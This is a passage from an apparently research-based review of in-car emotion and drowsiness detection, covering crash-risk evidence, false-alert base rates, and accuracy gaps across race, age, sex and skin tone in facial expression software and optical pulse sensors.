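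According to the AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*, the analysts had to exclude 204 of these crashes, or 23%. In some, glare, dark sunglasses or poor video hid the driver's eyes for too much of the period, and in others the driver was not in the seat for all of it. The brief does not give separate figures for these causes. The analysts were people examining the video afterwards, and software in the car would have had to work with the same pictures, though a modern near-infrared camera would cope better with darkness and some sunglasses.

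Experimenters often remove such difficulties in advance. Xiao and colleagues closed the sunroof and switched off the cabin lights to reduce reflections. They also told drivers not to talk to the experimenter except for safety reasons, and discarded any clips that contained conversation. They wanted to record only emotions caused by the road, which is reasonable for research, but a commercial system would have to work while the driver argues with a passenger or sings along to the radio.

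Talking is a particular problem because it moves muscles also used in smiling and other expressions. Zambrano and colleagues note that their measure of mouth opening, intended to detect yawns, also responds to speech and laughter. Their system raises an alarm only if a signal persists, which helps with a single word but less with a long conversation. Ignoring the face during speech would discard some of the most useful data, since drivers may well show the most emotion while talking.

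### Visible emotion and crash risk

The strongest argument for trying to solve these problems also comes from SHRP 2. In *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, Dingus, Guo and colleagues (2016) compared what drivers were doing just before the same 905 crashes with what they did in ordinary driving. All of the crashes caused injury or property damage.

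*Distractions and emotions* (Hankey, 2016), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that certain visible emotional states raised crash risk nearly tenfold. Using a hand-held phone raised it nearly fourfold. Driving well above the speed limit raised it about 13-fold, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016).

The tenfold figure is relative to "model driving", in which the driver is alert, attentive and sober. Hankey also reports that drivers are distracted for more than half of their trips, at double the risk. An emotional driver would therefore be less than ten times as likely to crash as a typical driver.

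It is also unclear how much of the extra risk emotion causes. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of research for doctors, the researchers judged impairment from the 20 seconds of video just before the crash. Some drivers may have looked distressed because they could see the collision coming. Others may have been speeding or arguing on the phone, which are dangerous whatever the driver's mood.

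Other evidence supports a link between anger and aggressive driving. Braun and colleagues cite an on-road study of 44 people, the driving diaries of 100 British drivers, and a separate analysis of SHRP 2 by Precht and colleagues, mentioned earlier. In that analysis, angry drivers drove more aggressively but handled the car about as well as neutral ones. Anger may therefore be dangerous mainly because it leads people to take risks on purpose. If so, steering and lane position would reveal little about it, which strengthens the case for watching the driver directly.

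The crash study's finding applies only to emotions strong enough for an observer to notice, because people identified the emotional drivers by watching video. This is somewhat encouraging for camera-based detection, since the riskiest known cases are also the most visible. But it gives no reason to think that detecting faint signs of irritation would prevent crashes.

### How many alerts would be right

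Strong visible emotion is rare, so most alerts would be false even if the system were far more sensitive than the one in the earlier example, which found 40% of angry clips. Suppose a system detects 90% of angry moments (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of the others (its specificity). No road study has shown that a system can do this for spontaneous anger in new drivers. If drivers are angry 1% of the time, then among 10,000 short segments of driving:

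- 100 are angry, and the system detects 90 of them.
- 9,900 are not angry, and the system wrongly flags 495 of them.
- The system gives 585 alerts, of which 90, or about 15%, are correct.

The 1% prevalence is the share of driving in which the emotion is present. SHRP 2 offers a more realistic value. NEJM Journal Watch reports that its drivers were visibly impaired in 1.92% of ordinary driving segments. That figure includes impairment from drugs, alcohol and drowsiness as well as emotion, so visible emotion alone must be rarer. Even at 1.92%, only about 26% of alerts would be correct. If emotion accounted for a tenth of that impairment, or about 0.2% of driving, the share of correct alerts would fall to 3.5%.

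The Chongqing drivers labelled about 10% of their images as showing some emotion, a much higher figure than in SHRP 2. They reported what they felt, including happiness and mild annoyance, whereas the SHRP 2 researchers recorded what they could see.

| Share of driving with the emotion | Basis | Correct alerts per 10,000 segments | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Assumed share of visible impairment | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
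| 1% | Illustration | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1.92% | All visible impairment in SHRP 2 | 173 | 490 | 26% |
| 10% | Any emotion, as reported in Chongqing | 900 | 450 | 67% |

A system that reports any emotion could therefore be right most of the time, but if it warned only of strong anger, most of its warnings would be false. Surveys of angry driving don't change this, because they can count a driver who was aggressive for only a few minutes in a year. In the AAA Foundation's *Aggressive driving and road rage*, 96% of 3,020 American drivers admitted to aggressive driving or road rage at least once in the past year. Some drivers in the same research also associated such behaviour with pleasure, so a camera might record an aggressive driver smiling.

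If the system made a separate judgement every 20 seconds, it would make 180 an hour, and with a specificity of 95%, about nine of those would be false alerts. A driver might not notice nine small changes to the cabin lighting, but could well be angered by nine spoken suggestions to calm down.

The rarity of visible emotion also limits the safety benefit of detecting it. If drivers showed emotion during 0.2% of driving time and it made a crash ten times as likely, about 2% of crashes would happen during those periods. At 1.92% of driving time, the share would be about 16%. Even a perfect detector could prevent only some of these crashes, because the car would still have to calm the driver down.

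Improving specificity would increase the share of correct alerts more than improving sensitivity. If anger is present 1% of the time, 15% of alerts are correct at 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share only to 17%, while raising specificity to 99.1% would raise it to about half.

Designers could try to make alerts more reliable by waiting for two positive results in a row. If anger lasted through both segments and the errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%, but also sensitivity from 90% to 81%. About 77% of alerts would then be correct at a prevalence of 1%. But a hot cabin or a low sun lasts much longer than 40 seconds, so an error in one segment makes an error in the next more likely. Only long recordings of ordinary trips can show how much of the improvement would remain, and researchers would need to report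 false alerts per hour of driving alongside accuracy.

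## Accuracy of face reading across race, culture, age and sex

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of drivers. For example, the nine false alerts an hour in the earlier calculation could be an average of three in one group and 15 in another of the same size. Researchers have looked for such differences mainly in photographs and hardly at all in cars.

### Western and Eastern faces

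Li, Yeh and Huang (2023), in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, tested two programs that many researchers use, Noldus's commercial FaceReader and the open-source DeepFace. The test pictures came from two collections of white adults and two of Taiwanese adults, all posing emotions in good light against a plain background. The researchers kept only pictures on which at least 90% of human raters agreed. Few pictures of fear or disgust passed, so they analysed four expressions.

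FaceReader labelled 99.6% of the Western faces correctly and 89.0% of the Eastern ones. DeepFace scored 87.1% and 76.5%. The gap was widest for anger and sadness in FaceReader and for sadness in DeepFace:

| Expression | FaceReader, Western | FaceReader, Eastern | DeepFace, Western | DeepFace, Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Surprised | 100% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 65.2% |
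| Angry | 98.2% | 64.7% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
| Sad | 100% | 58.7% | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| Average of the four | 99.6% | 78.0% | 83.2% | 65.8% |

The last row gives balanced accuracy, where the gap for FaceReader is about 22 points, compared with 11 in the overall figures. Both programs recognise smiles well, and happy faces made up 58% of the Eastern pictures but only 41% of the Western ones, which gave the Eastern pictures a larger boost in overall accuracy. That boost would not carry over to a car system designed to detect anger.

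Both programs did worst on older people. Only the Taiwanese collections included older adults. In those collections, FaceReader's accuracy was 91.8% for younger faces and 77.3% for older ones, and DeepFace's was 79.9% and 61.0%. FaceReader recognised only three of the 12 angry older faces, a sample too small to give a precise rate. Age doesn't explain the whole difference between the Western and Eastern results, since FaceReader was also less accurate on younger Taiwanese adults than on the Western faces. Sex made no measurable difference. FaceReader correctly identified the emotion for 92% of the men and 93% of the women.

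Li, Yeh and Huang used FaceReader's separate model for East Asian faces on the Taiwanese pictures, so the gap did not come from choosing the wrong setting. FaceReader's near-perfect score on the Western collections might partly reflect training on them, since they are popular in this field, but DeepFace was trained on FER2013, the general collection mentioned earlier, and it showed a gap too. FaceReader's scores on the two Taiwanese collections, 92.8% and 78.3%, differed by more than the East-West gap. The harder collection contained many older people, and its raters' scores came as averages for four groups, so the check on picture quality was not quite the same.

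The comparison can't separate race from culture either, because the Taiwanese models differed from the Western ones in both. One Western collection included Moroccan Dutch men, who might have helped separate the two, but Li, Yeh and Huang left them out.

### Measurement invariance

A measure has measurement invariance if a score means the same thing in every group. For a program that names expressions, the probability of each output should depend on the expression and not on the group:

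P(output | expression, group) = P(output | expression)

FaceReader's results for sadness break this rule. If 100 Western and 100 Taiwanese drivers all posed the same clear sadness, FaceReader would label about 100 of the Western drivers and 59 of the Taiwanese drivers as sad, assuming it performed as it did in the test. A carmaker comparing the two markets might conclude that Taiwanese drivers were happier, although the difference came from the software.

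Li, Yeh and Huang suggest that researchers can still compare happiness across races. That is reasonable for FaceReader, but DeepFace recognised every happy Western face and missed more than one in ten of the Eastern ones.

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness use a closely related condition called equalised odds, which requires equal rates of correct detections and of false alarms across groups. A system could be 90% accurate for two groups and still fail this condition, if its errors were mostly missed anger in the first group and mostly calm people judged angry in the second. Drivers in the second group would then receive most of the unwanted advice to calm down.

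### Skin tone, sex and covered faces

Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment*, tested an emotion classifier on 3,446 photographs from AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the web, and compared its accuracy across six skin types. Accuracy ranged from 69.8% for the second-lightest type to 58.6% for the darkest, but no difference between skin types was statistically significant.

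This is weak evidence of equal treatment. Only 0.8% of the pictures, or about 28, showed the darkest skin type, so the true accuracy for that group could be anywhere from about 40% to 77%. The researchers estimated skin type from the colour of 100 pixels beside the nose, so a light-skinned person in shadow could count as dark-skinned.

Accuracy was 64.0% for partly covered faces and 63.3% for uncovered ones. Microsoft's software classified the faces as covered or uncovered, and the covered category does not distinguish sunglasses from a scarf or a hand. The result for sex is unclear because the paper's figures are 65.6% for women and 61.2% for men, but its text describes a difference of 1.6 points in favour of men.

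Labeling errors also limit what this test can detect. Two human annotators of AffectNet agreed on only 60.7% of the test pictures, so some of the classifier's "errors" are probably reasonable readings of ambiguous faces.

### Smiling faces labelled as negative

Lauren Rhue's 2018 study of professional basketball players drew wide attention to racial bias in emotion recognition software. Rhue tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on photographs of the players, and both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even after Rhue controlled for how much they smiled, according to the passage quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of how companies disclose AI incidents. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this difference disappeared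 as the smiles widened.

Those results describe software from 2018, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire emotion inference from its service. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) looked for a similar pattern in two newer research models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, which Zambrano and colleagues used to train their driver system. They ran both models on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 faces with seven race labels assigned by observers, and examined 2,650 of the results.

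They then took the faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, and checked how many were smiling or neutral:

| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

Among the faces labeled negative, 84% of the Black faces and 56% of the White faces were smiling or neutral. The difference in smiling from White faces was not statistically significant for Latino or Middle Eastern faces, but every non-White group had significantly more neutral faces than the White group.

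Khan and Stinson assume that an unbiased model would give smiling people the same percentage of the negative labels in each group, which is true only if people in each group smile equally often. Suppose a model labels 5% of smiling faces and 60% of unhappy faces as negative, regardless of race. In a group with 800 smiling and 100 unhappy faces, 40 of the 100 negative labels (40%) would go to smiling people. In a group with 600 smiling and 200 unhappy faces, 30 of the 150 (20%) would, although the model treats both groups alike. It would be better to compare the share of all smiling faces that get a negative label, as equalised odds requires. Rhue's control for smiling partly avoids this problem, and the result for Face++ with that control pointed the same way.

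### Too few people of some groups

Both programs and research models learn mostly from faces of younger white people. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) combined the AffectNet, RAF-DB, FER2013 and ExpW collections into about 405,000 training pictures, and estimated that 59.1% of the faces were White, 13.5% Asian, 8.3% Black and 1.9% Indian. Men made up 62.1%. People over 54 made up 1.0%, which fits the poor results for older faces in the Taiwanese pictures.

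These shares are rough because the researchers used DeepFace to estimate age, sex and race. They argue that its mistakes affect all groups equally. But according to *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of a very large collection of web images, DeepFace identified race correctly for only 68% of faces in the FairFace dataset. A related tool was right for 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of others, so such mistakes can be more common for some groups than for others.

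A shortage of examples is most harmful when it affects one emotion within a group. Angry faces made up 10.6% of the men's pictures in the combined collections but 3.7% of the women's. A model could raise its average accuracy by using a male face as a clue to anger, which would produce more false alarms for men and more missed anger for women. *Unmasking LAION-5B* found the same association in web images, with men over-represented among angry faces and women among happy ones. But it used software to label the expressions, so the software's bias may account for part of the pattern.

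Hosseini and colleagues then trained or adapted seven models on the combined pictures. The table shows how much each model's recall for anger (the share of angry faces it found) differed by sex and race. The overall bias score runs from 0 to 100 and averages four fairness criteria, each taken from the expression with the worst result on that criterion.

| Model | Average accuracy | Anger gap by sex | Anger gap by race | Overall bias score |
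|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER | 62.4% | 11.6 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| CEPrompt | 61.7% | 11.6 | 6.6 | 15.4 |
| ViT | 59.2% | 11.0 | 10.4 | 19.0 |
| MobileNet | 57.3% | 4.6 | 4.8 | 15.6 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1% | 8.5 | 5.7 | 15.3 |
| ResNet | 54.7% | 9.0 | 2.9 | 14.6 |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 15.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |

Race produced the largest gaps overall, but for anger the gap between men and women was larger than the racial gap in six of the seven models. This seems to conflict with Li, Yeh and Huang, who found no difference by sex. Their pictures showed clear expressions that nearly all raters agreed on. Web pictures are more ambiguous, which may make a model more likely to rely on a person's sex.

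More accurate models were not reliably fairer. ResNet had the lowest bias score but the second-lowest accuracy, and ViT was more accurate than ResNet but had the highest bias score. A carmaker that chose a model by average accuracy alone could therefore end up with a more biased one.

### Vision-language models

CLIP, the least accurate model in that comparison, is an early vision-language model. Hosseini and colleagues only fine-tuned it, and they think full training might help. Newer and larger models may do better, but few audits have compared how well these models read emotion in different groups.

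*Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) tested several vision-language models alongside FaceReader 10. All the systems were biased towards "happy", and the vision-language models often had F1 scores near zero for fear or anger. A system with that bias would miss most of the states that matter for safety, though it would rarely annoy a calm driver.

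The study compared systems rather than groups of people. FaceReader did worse than random guessing on CREMA-D, a set of video clips of 91 actors chosen to vary in age and ethnicity. The actors' diversity may have contributed, but the clips also show people speaking, often with weaker expressions. FaceReader's accuracy also fell sharply on clips of 24 mostly white actors, so it had trouble with moving, talking faces even when the actors were not very diverse.

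FaceReader's developers report accuracies of 98.7% and 97.2% on two collections of photographs. According to Salas-Cáceres and colleagues, one collection shows 30 white Polish actors and the other shows 22 Dutch-born actors, some with Turkish or Moroccan heritage. Neither figure measures how well the software would read the face of a driver in Lagos or Seoul.

*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that process text, images, video and sound. It did not test emotion recognition, but its results show that general-purpose models can also process some groups' faces less accurately. When deciding whether two pictures showed the same person, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 94.5% of Black women and 80.1% of Asian women. Three smaller open models estimated the age of people over 70 to within five years only 8% to 32% of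 the time. Differences were larger in tasks that used sound, so a carmaker could not assume that reading the voice instead would be fairer.

### Biased labels

More pictures of a neglected group will not help if annotators label them unfairly. Khan and Stinson cite research in which people judged expressions more negatively when they thought the person was of another race. They also cite evidence that people in schools are more likely to see Black children than white children as angry.

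If an annotator labels a calm Black driver "angry", a model that repeats the label is scored as correct. It could reach 100% accuracy in every group and still treat Black drivers unfairly. Audits that score a model against these labels can't detect this bias, which is a good reason to check for something visible, such as a smile, as Khan and Stinson did.

They had also hoped to test whether the annotators of AffectNet and RAF-DB were biased against dark-skinned people. But only 4% of the 761 training pictures they sampled, about 30 across all emotions, showed the darkest skin tones. This shortage also made it hard to tell whether the labels were biased.

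### Light in the cabin

Poor light can also make accuracy differ between groups. When a bright window is behind the driver, a camera may shorten its exposure and record the face as dark, with little detail. Dark skin reflects less visible light, so the details that distinguish a frown can disappear sooner.

Among the driving studies, only the pedestrian experiment by van Elburg and colleagues shows a direct sign of this problem. They filmed faces in dim light with a low-resolution colour webcam, and skin tone was one reason the software could not read some of them. They don't report how many people they excluded for each reason. Excluding unreadable faces also makes a system look fairer than it is, because the results omit the people it fails on. DeepFace, for example, returned a result for every Western face but failed to return one for nine Taiwanese faces, and Li, Yeh and Huang did not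 count those nine failures as errors.

*Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science*, however, compared face-detection programs on recordings from child research and found no significant difference by race or ethnicity, though its sample was small. Detecting a face is also easier than reading an expression, and a program could find every face but still misread expressions more often in some groups.

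The near-infrared cameras common in driver monitoring should reduce the effect of skin tone. Melanin absorbs much less near-infrared light than visible light, so light and dark skin look more alike. The camera's own lamp also makes the lighting steadier. But these cameras don't address differences in eye shape, biased labels or cultural differences in expression. Their images also differ from most of the large training collections, which consist of ordinary colour photographs.

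Such mismatches can lower accuracy. When Hosseini and colleagues trained a model on three of their four collections, it scored 57.0% on new pictures from those three and 45.9% on AffectNet, the collection they had left out. A network could also identify which collection a picture came from, though it often made mistakes involving RAF-DB. This suggests that each collection has its own typical lighting, cropping or picture quality. A carmaker that adapted a model trained on colour pictures to near-infrared video would need to test its accuracy for each group again, because the differences between groups may change with the kind of picture.

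### Cultural differences in expression

Some of the gap may come from real differences in how people express emotion. In *Facial expressions of emotion are not culturally universal*, Jack, Garrod and colleagues (2012) showed computer-generated faces making random movements to 15 white Western and 15 East Asian observers. The observers named the emotion they saw, if any, and rated its intensity. The researchers used thousands of these answers to work out which facial movements each person associated with each emotion. The Westerners had a distinct pattern for each of the six classic emotions, but the East Asians' patterns overlapped, especially for surprise, fear, disgust and anger. East Asian observers also relied more on early movements of the faces' eyes to judge intensity.

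Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) asked Americans and Himba people in a remote part of Namibia to sort photographs of posed faces by emotion. The Americans sorted them roughly as basic-emotion theory predicts, but the Himba did not. When the researchers supplied words for the emotions, both groups came closer to the predicted pattern, but substantial differences remained. Earlier experiments that supplied such words may therefore have made recognition look more universal than it is.

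Much larger studies have found evidence of similarity across cultures. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in the same contexts, such as weddings or sports, and about 70% of this pattern was common to 12 world regions. In Cowen and colleagues' later study of reactions to videos, described above, people in Japan, North America and Europe used similar facial movements for similar feelings, but many movements differed in intensity in Japan.

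Jack and Gendron studied what people see in a face, which may not match what people show when they feel something. Cowen's worldwide study examined faces in natural settings, but it used software trained on the judgements of English-speaking raters in India, which could apply that group's reading of faces to the rest of the world. Cowen and his colleagues also did not ask the people in the videos what they felt.

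Most plausibly, people across cultures share many facial expressions but differ in how strongly and how often they show them. A difference in intensity would still affect software, because a detection threshold that suits expressive drivers would miss milder signs in others, and lowering it would cause more false alarms among the expressive drivers.

Culture alone probably doesn't explain FaceReader's trouble with Taiwanese faces. The people in the pictures were posing emotions on request, and nearly all human raters agreed on what the pictures showed. The faces therefore contained enough information for people to name the expressions, but the software failed to use it.

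### Who appears in driver datasets

General face datasets contain mostly white faces, but many of the main driver emotion datasets come from East Asia. Their participants are mostly young and, where researchers report sex, mostly men.

| Recordings | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| KMU-FED | 12 | Recorded by a South Korean university |
| InCarEmo | 25 | Chinese speakers |
| On-road recordings in Chongqing | 25 | 20 men and 5 women, aged 21 to 31 |
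| DEFE | 60 | Drivers in China, men and women |
| Li, Tan and colleagues | 40 | Drivers in China, 31 men and 9 women, average age 28 |
| ViE-Take | 21 | 12 men and 9 women, aged 23 to 29, from a college campus |
| Zambrano and colleagues | 27 | Ecuadorians aged 24 to 50 |
| NTHU | 36 | People of different ethnicities, mainly recorded for drowsiness |

The group of 40 drivers comes from the study by Li, Tan and colleagues (2022), *A multimodal psychological, physiological and behavioural dataset for human emotions in driving tasks*. *Factors influencing emotional driving* gives their ages and sexes, and reports that men outnumbered women by 3.4 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 among Chinese drivers. *ViE-Take*, a study of how emotion affects people who take over from an automated car, used a narrow age range to limit differences in emotional response. As a result, its data include no older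 drivers from which a model could learn.

The NTHU recordings are more varied. According to *Drivers' Comprehensive Emotion Recognition Based on HAM*, they include people of different ethnicities, day and night lighting, glasses and sunglasses. But the participants sat in a chair playing a simple driving game and made expressions on instruction, so the recordings share the weakness of other acted data.

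A system trained only on the East Asian driver recordings might well do worse on European drivers, the reverse of the gap in the photographs. Many developers start with a model trained on general faces and then adapt it to drivers. They would have to test the adapted model to know which groups it reads more accurately.

These datasets are also too small to reveal moderate differences. If accuracy varied as much among the Chongqing drivers as in KMU-FED, the standard error of a comparison between the 20 men and five women would be 10.54 × √(1/20 + 1/5), or about 5.3 points. Researchers could not distinguish a gap smaller than about ten points from chance. With 200 men and 200 women, they could detect a gap of about two points.

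No public audit appears to compare how an emotion system in a production car performs across racial groups, ages or sexes. Published driver studies rarely, if ever, break down their emotion results by these groups. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025), which covers driver behaviour rather than emotion, recommends comparing performance by skin tone, eyewear, head coverings and lighting. The same comparisons, plus age and sex, would be a sensible minimum for emotion recognition.

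### Narrow eyes and drowsiness alerts

Drowsiness detection provides the clearest example of how a facial difference can cause false alarms in a car. Yang and colleagues describe a common method in their work on InCarEmo. Software marks six points around the eye and calculates the eye aspect ratio:

EAR = (‖p₂ − p₆‖ + ‖p₃ − p₅‖) / (2‖p₁ − p₄‖)

The numerator adds two distances between the upper and lower eyelids, and p₁ and p₄ are the corners of the eye. The system counts the eye as closed when the ratio falls below a fixed threshold, and uses the share of frames in which the eye is closed as a sign of fatigue.

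Suppose two alert drivers both have eyes that are 30 pixels wide in the picture. One driver's eyelids are nine pixels apart, giving a height-to-width ratio of 0.30, and the other's are six pixels apart, giving 0.20. A system that treats any ratio below 0.21 as closed would count the second driver's eyes as closed all the time.

Drivers have complained of this problem. In 2022, Chinese media reported that the owner of an Xpeng car said its assisted-driving system had mistaken his small eyes for a sign that he was falling asleep. Such complaints show that the error can happen, even in a car from a Chinese company that sells mainly to Chinese drivers, but they do not show how often. They are not direct evidence about emotion recognition, but emotion software also uses the eyelids, for example to detect the wide eyes of fear or the tightened eyes of anger. Judging everyone's eyes by the same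 standard could therefore cause similar mistakes.

### What mitigation can achieve

The most direct remedy is to collect more pictures of neglected groups. This should help when a model has seen too few examples, provided the new pictures cover every emotion. A collection with equal numbers of men and women would still link anger to men if most of the angry faces were male. Hosseini and colleagues counted 336 combinations of expression, age group, sex and race, and found that a large share of their pictures fell into only eight of these combinations.

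Reweighting is cheaper because it uses existing pictures. During training, the developer gives more weight to the model's mistakes on a rare group. In the combined collections, people aged 16 to 32 outnumbered people over 54 by about 60 to 1, so each picture of an older person would need about 60 times the weight to give the groups equal influence. But only about 0.1% of the pictures, or some 400, showed angry people over 54. Extra weight can't add the variety that those 400 pictures lack, and it magnifies any errors in their labels.

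Neither remedy is certain to work, even with good labels. Hosseini and colleagues review studies in which unfair results persisted after researchers had addressed problems in the data. In one, adding altered copies of the training pictures helped little when the model itself was biased. In others, the design of the network introduced bias, or part of the network attended less to darker-skinned faces. FaceReader's specialised East Asian model, a commercial example, also left a large gap. Using such a model in a car would also require asking drivers their ethnicity or guessing it from their faces.

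Personal calibration avoids that question by comparing each driver with their own normal measurements. If the eye-closure threshold were 70% of each driver's normal ratio, it would be 0.21 for the driver with wider eyes and 0.14 for the one with narrower eyes, and the false alarms in the example would stop. The same method could correct for naturally low brows or downturned lips, which a system might otherwise classify as anger or sadness. Valergaki and colleagues' stress model relied on a similar comparison.

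Calibration requires a period when the driver is calm and awake. If the system learned its baseline from a driver tired after a night shift, it might treat half-closed eyes as normal. Calibration corrects only the baseline, though. Two people with the same neutral face may show anger differently, and the system could learn this only from reliably labeled recordings of each driver when angry. Calibration also cannot help a driver whose face the camera fails to find.

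## Accuracy of bodily sensors across skin tone, age and health

Measuring a driver's pulse or skin conductance could avoid some biases of face reading, because these signals don't depend on how a culture expresses anger or how annotators label a smile, but it has biases of its own. Skin colour affects optical pulse sensors, some people's skin conductance barely responds to anything, and age, illness and medication change the heart's rhythm. Nearly all the evidence on these differences comes from laboratories and clinics, because studies in cars rarely compare groups of drivers.

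### How melanin weakens an optical signal

Melanin, the pigment in the outer layer of skin, absorbs some of an optical pulse sensor's light as it enters and leaves the skin. It absorbs ultraviolet light most and visible light progressively less towards the red end of the spectrum, according to *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring*. It therefore absorbs more green light than red. Wristbands often use green light anyway because movement disrupts its signal less, according to *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data*.

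Suppose a sensor receives 100 units of light back from a light-skinned wrist, and each heartbeat changes that amount by one unit. If extra melanin in a darker wrist halves the light on its way in and again on its way out, the sensor receives 25 units, and each heartbeat changes that amount by 0.25. The rhythm is the same, but if the sensor's electronics add 0.2 units of noise in both cases, the pulse signal falls from 5 times the noise to 1.25 times.

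A wristband can compensate for a weak signal with a brighter lamp, though this drains the battery faster, but a camera that relies on daylight cannot. Heart rate is fairly robust because it depends only on the timing of the pulse, whereas blood pressure estimates also need its height and shape, as *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) points out. Heart-rate variability is less robust than heart rate because a single mistimed beat can distort it.

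Body weight may affect the accuracy of optical heart-rate sensors more than skin colour does. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) cites computer simulations in which the pulsing share of the returning light fell by up to 15% between the lightest and darkest skin, and by more than 60% between normal weight and severe obesity.

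### Wrist sensors in the laboratory

*Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of ten studies of wrist sensors. Four found no difference by skin tone, four found larger errors on darker skin and two had mixed results.

*Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (Bent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study to find no significant overall effect of skin tone on heart-rate error. It tested six devices on 53 people, spread about equally over the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest skin) to VI (darkest). At rest, the average error was largest for type VI (10.6 beats per minute) and smallest for type V (8.6), so it did not rise steadily with pigmentation. The accuracy of heart-rate variability didn't differ significantly between skin tones either.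 The variability result matters more for stress detection, but it needs replication, since *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones*, a review of smartwatch studies, describes differences in heart-rate variability by pigmentation as underexplored.

Exercise can widen the gap in heart-rate accuracy between light and dark skin. Hung, Serwa and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, compared a Fitbit with a chest strap on 25 people. At rest, the Fitbit's average error was 2.3 beats per minute for light skin and 3.0 for dark skin. During hard cycling, it was 3.5 for light skin and 16.5 for dark skin. All eight people in the light-skinned group were women, compared with three of the nine in the dark-skinned group, so skin tone may not explain the whole gap. The resting figures are probably the better guide to accuracy in a car,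 because drivers move less than cyclists.

Average errors also leave out readings a device fails to produce. Mulholland and colleagues measured the skin colour of 28 people with an optical instrument rather than by eye. Skin colour did not affect the error of an Apple or a Garmin watch, and it added only about one beat per minute to the error of an armband. But the ten people with dark skin, 36% of the group, accounted for 85% of the armband's unexplained missing data and for 56% to 62% of the extreme errors on each device. The researchers removed those extreme errors before comparing accuracy. Bent and colleagues, who also looked for missing data, found no significant difference by skin tone.

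Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel out in an average. *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation* (Singh, 2024) pooled four studies of wearables and found no significant average heart-rate bias for any skin tone. However, 95% of the errors were expected to fall between about −16 and +14 beats per minute for light skin, and between −34 and +33 for dark skin. The dark-skinned group had only 16 people, probably all from Bent's study, since the other three studies recruited nobody darker than type IV.

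Kostrna and colleagues tested four watches on 58 Hispanic adults as they cycled. The average error was 2.9% for skin type III, 2.7% for type IV and 4.5% for type V, though only four people had type V skin. At a pulse of 75, an error of 4.5% is only about three beats per minute. For a seated driver with a good wristband, skin tone probably makes little difference to average heart rate. Gaps in the data and occasional large errors matter more.

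### Pulse measured from video

Cameras are more vulnerable because they pick up a fainter signal from further away. Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Skin Type and Gender*, combined three sets of colour videos, none of them from cars. The table shows the errors of one standard method:

| Skin type | People | Videos | Average error, beats per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
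| I | 1 | 12 | 3.4 |
| II | 23 | 181 | 4.1 |
| III | 22 | 148 | 4.2 |
| IV | 20 | 58 | 2.1 |
| V | 6 | 14 | 3.2 |
| VI | 2 | 4 | 13.6 |

The error was much larger for the darkest skin (type VI), but that figure comes from four videos of two people. The error did not rise steadily from type I to type V. One neural network recovered the clearest pulse from types II to IV but did worse on type VI than any of the four simpler methods. It had been trained on 25 people, none with type V or VI skin.

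The training data for measuring pulse from video often lacks ethnic diversity. *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* (Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi, 2025) examined 100 studies that used this method. The most popular dataset, used in 26% of the studies, shows mostly white people. Fewer than 5% used BP4D+, one of the few ethnically diverse datasets.

Two studies found no effect of skin tone, but neither is conclusive. In *Evaluation of biases in remote photoplethysmography methods*, Dasari, Arul Prakash and colleagues (2021) used a phone to film people sitting indoors in India and Sierra Leone. They tested five methods and reported an average error of about one beat per minute. That average is small largely because errors cancelled out: one method was off by 15 beats per minute in one direction and another by 14 in the other. The researchers also compared the distributions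 of measured pulse rates in the two countries, but these could look alike even if individual errors were larger in one country.

*The Evaluation of Remote Monitoring Technology Across Participants With Different Skin Tones* (Talukdar, De Deus and Sehgal, 2023) likewise found no effect of skin tone in about 330 videos of 90 people. Two of the three authors worked for the company Vastmindz, so independent replication would be useful.

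### Near-infrared light and results from cars

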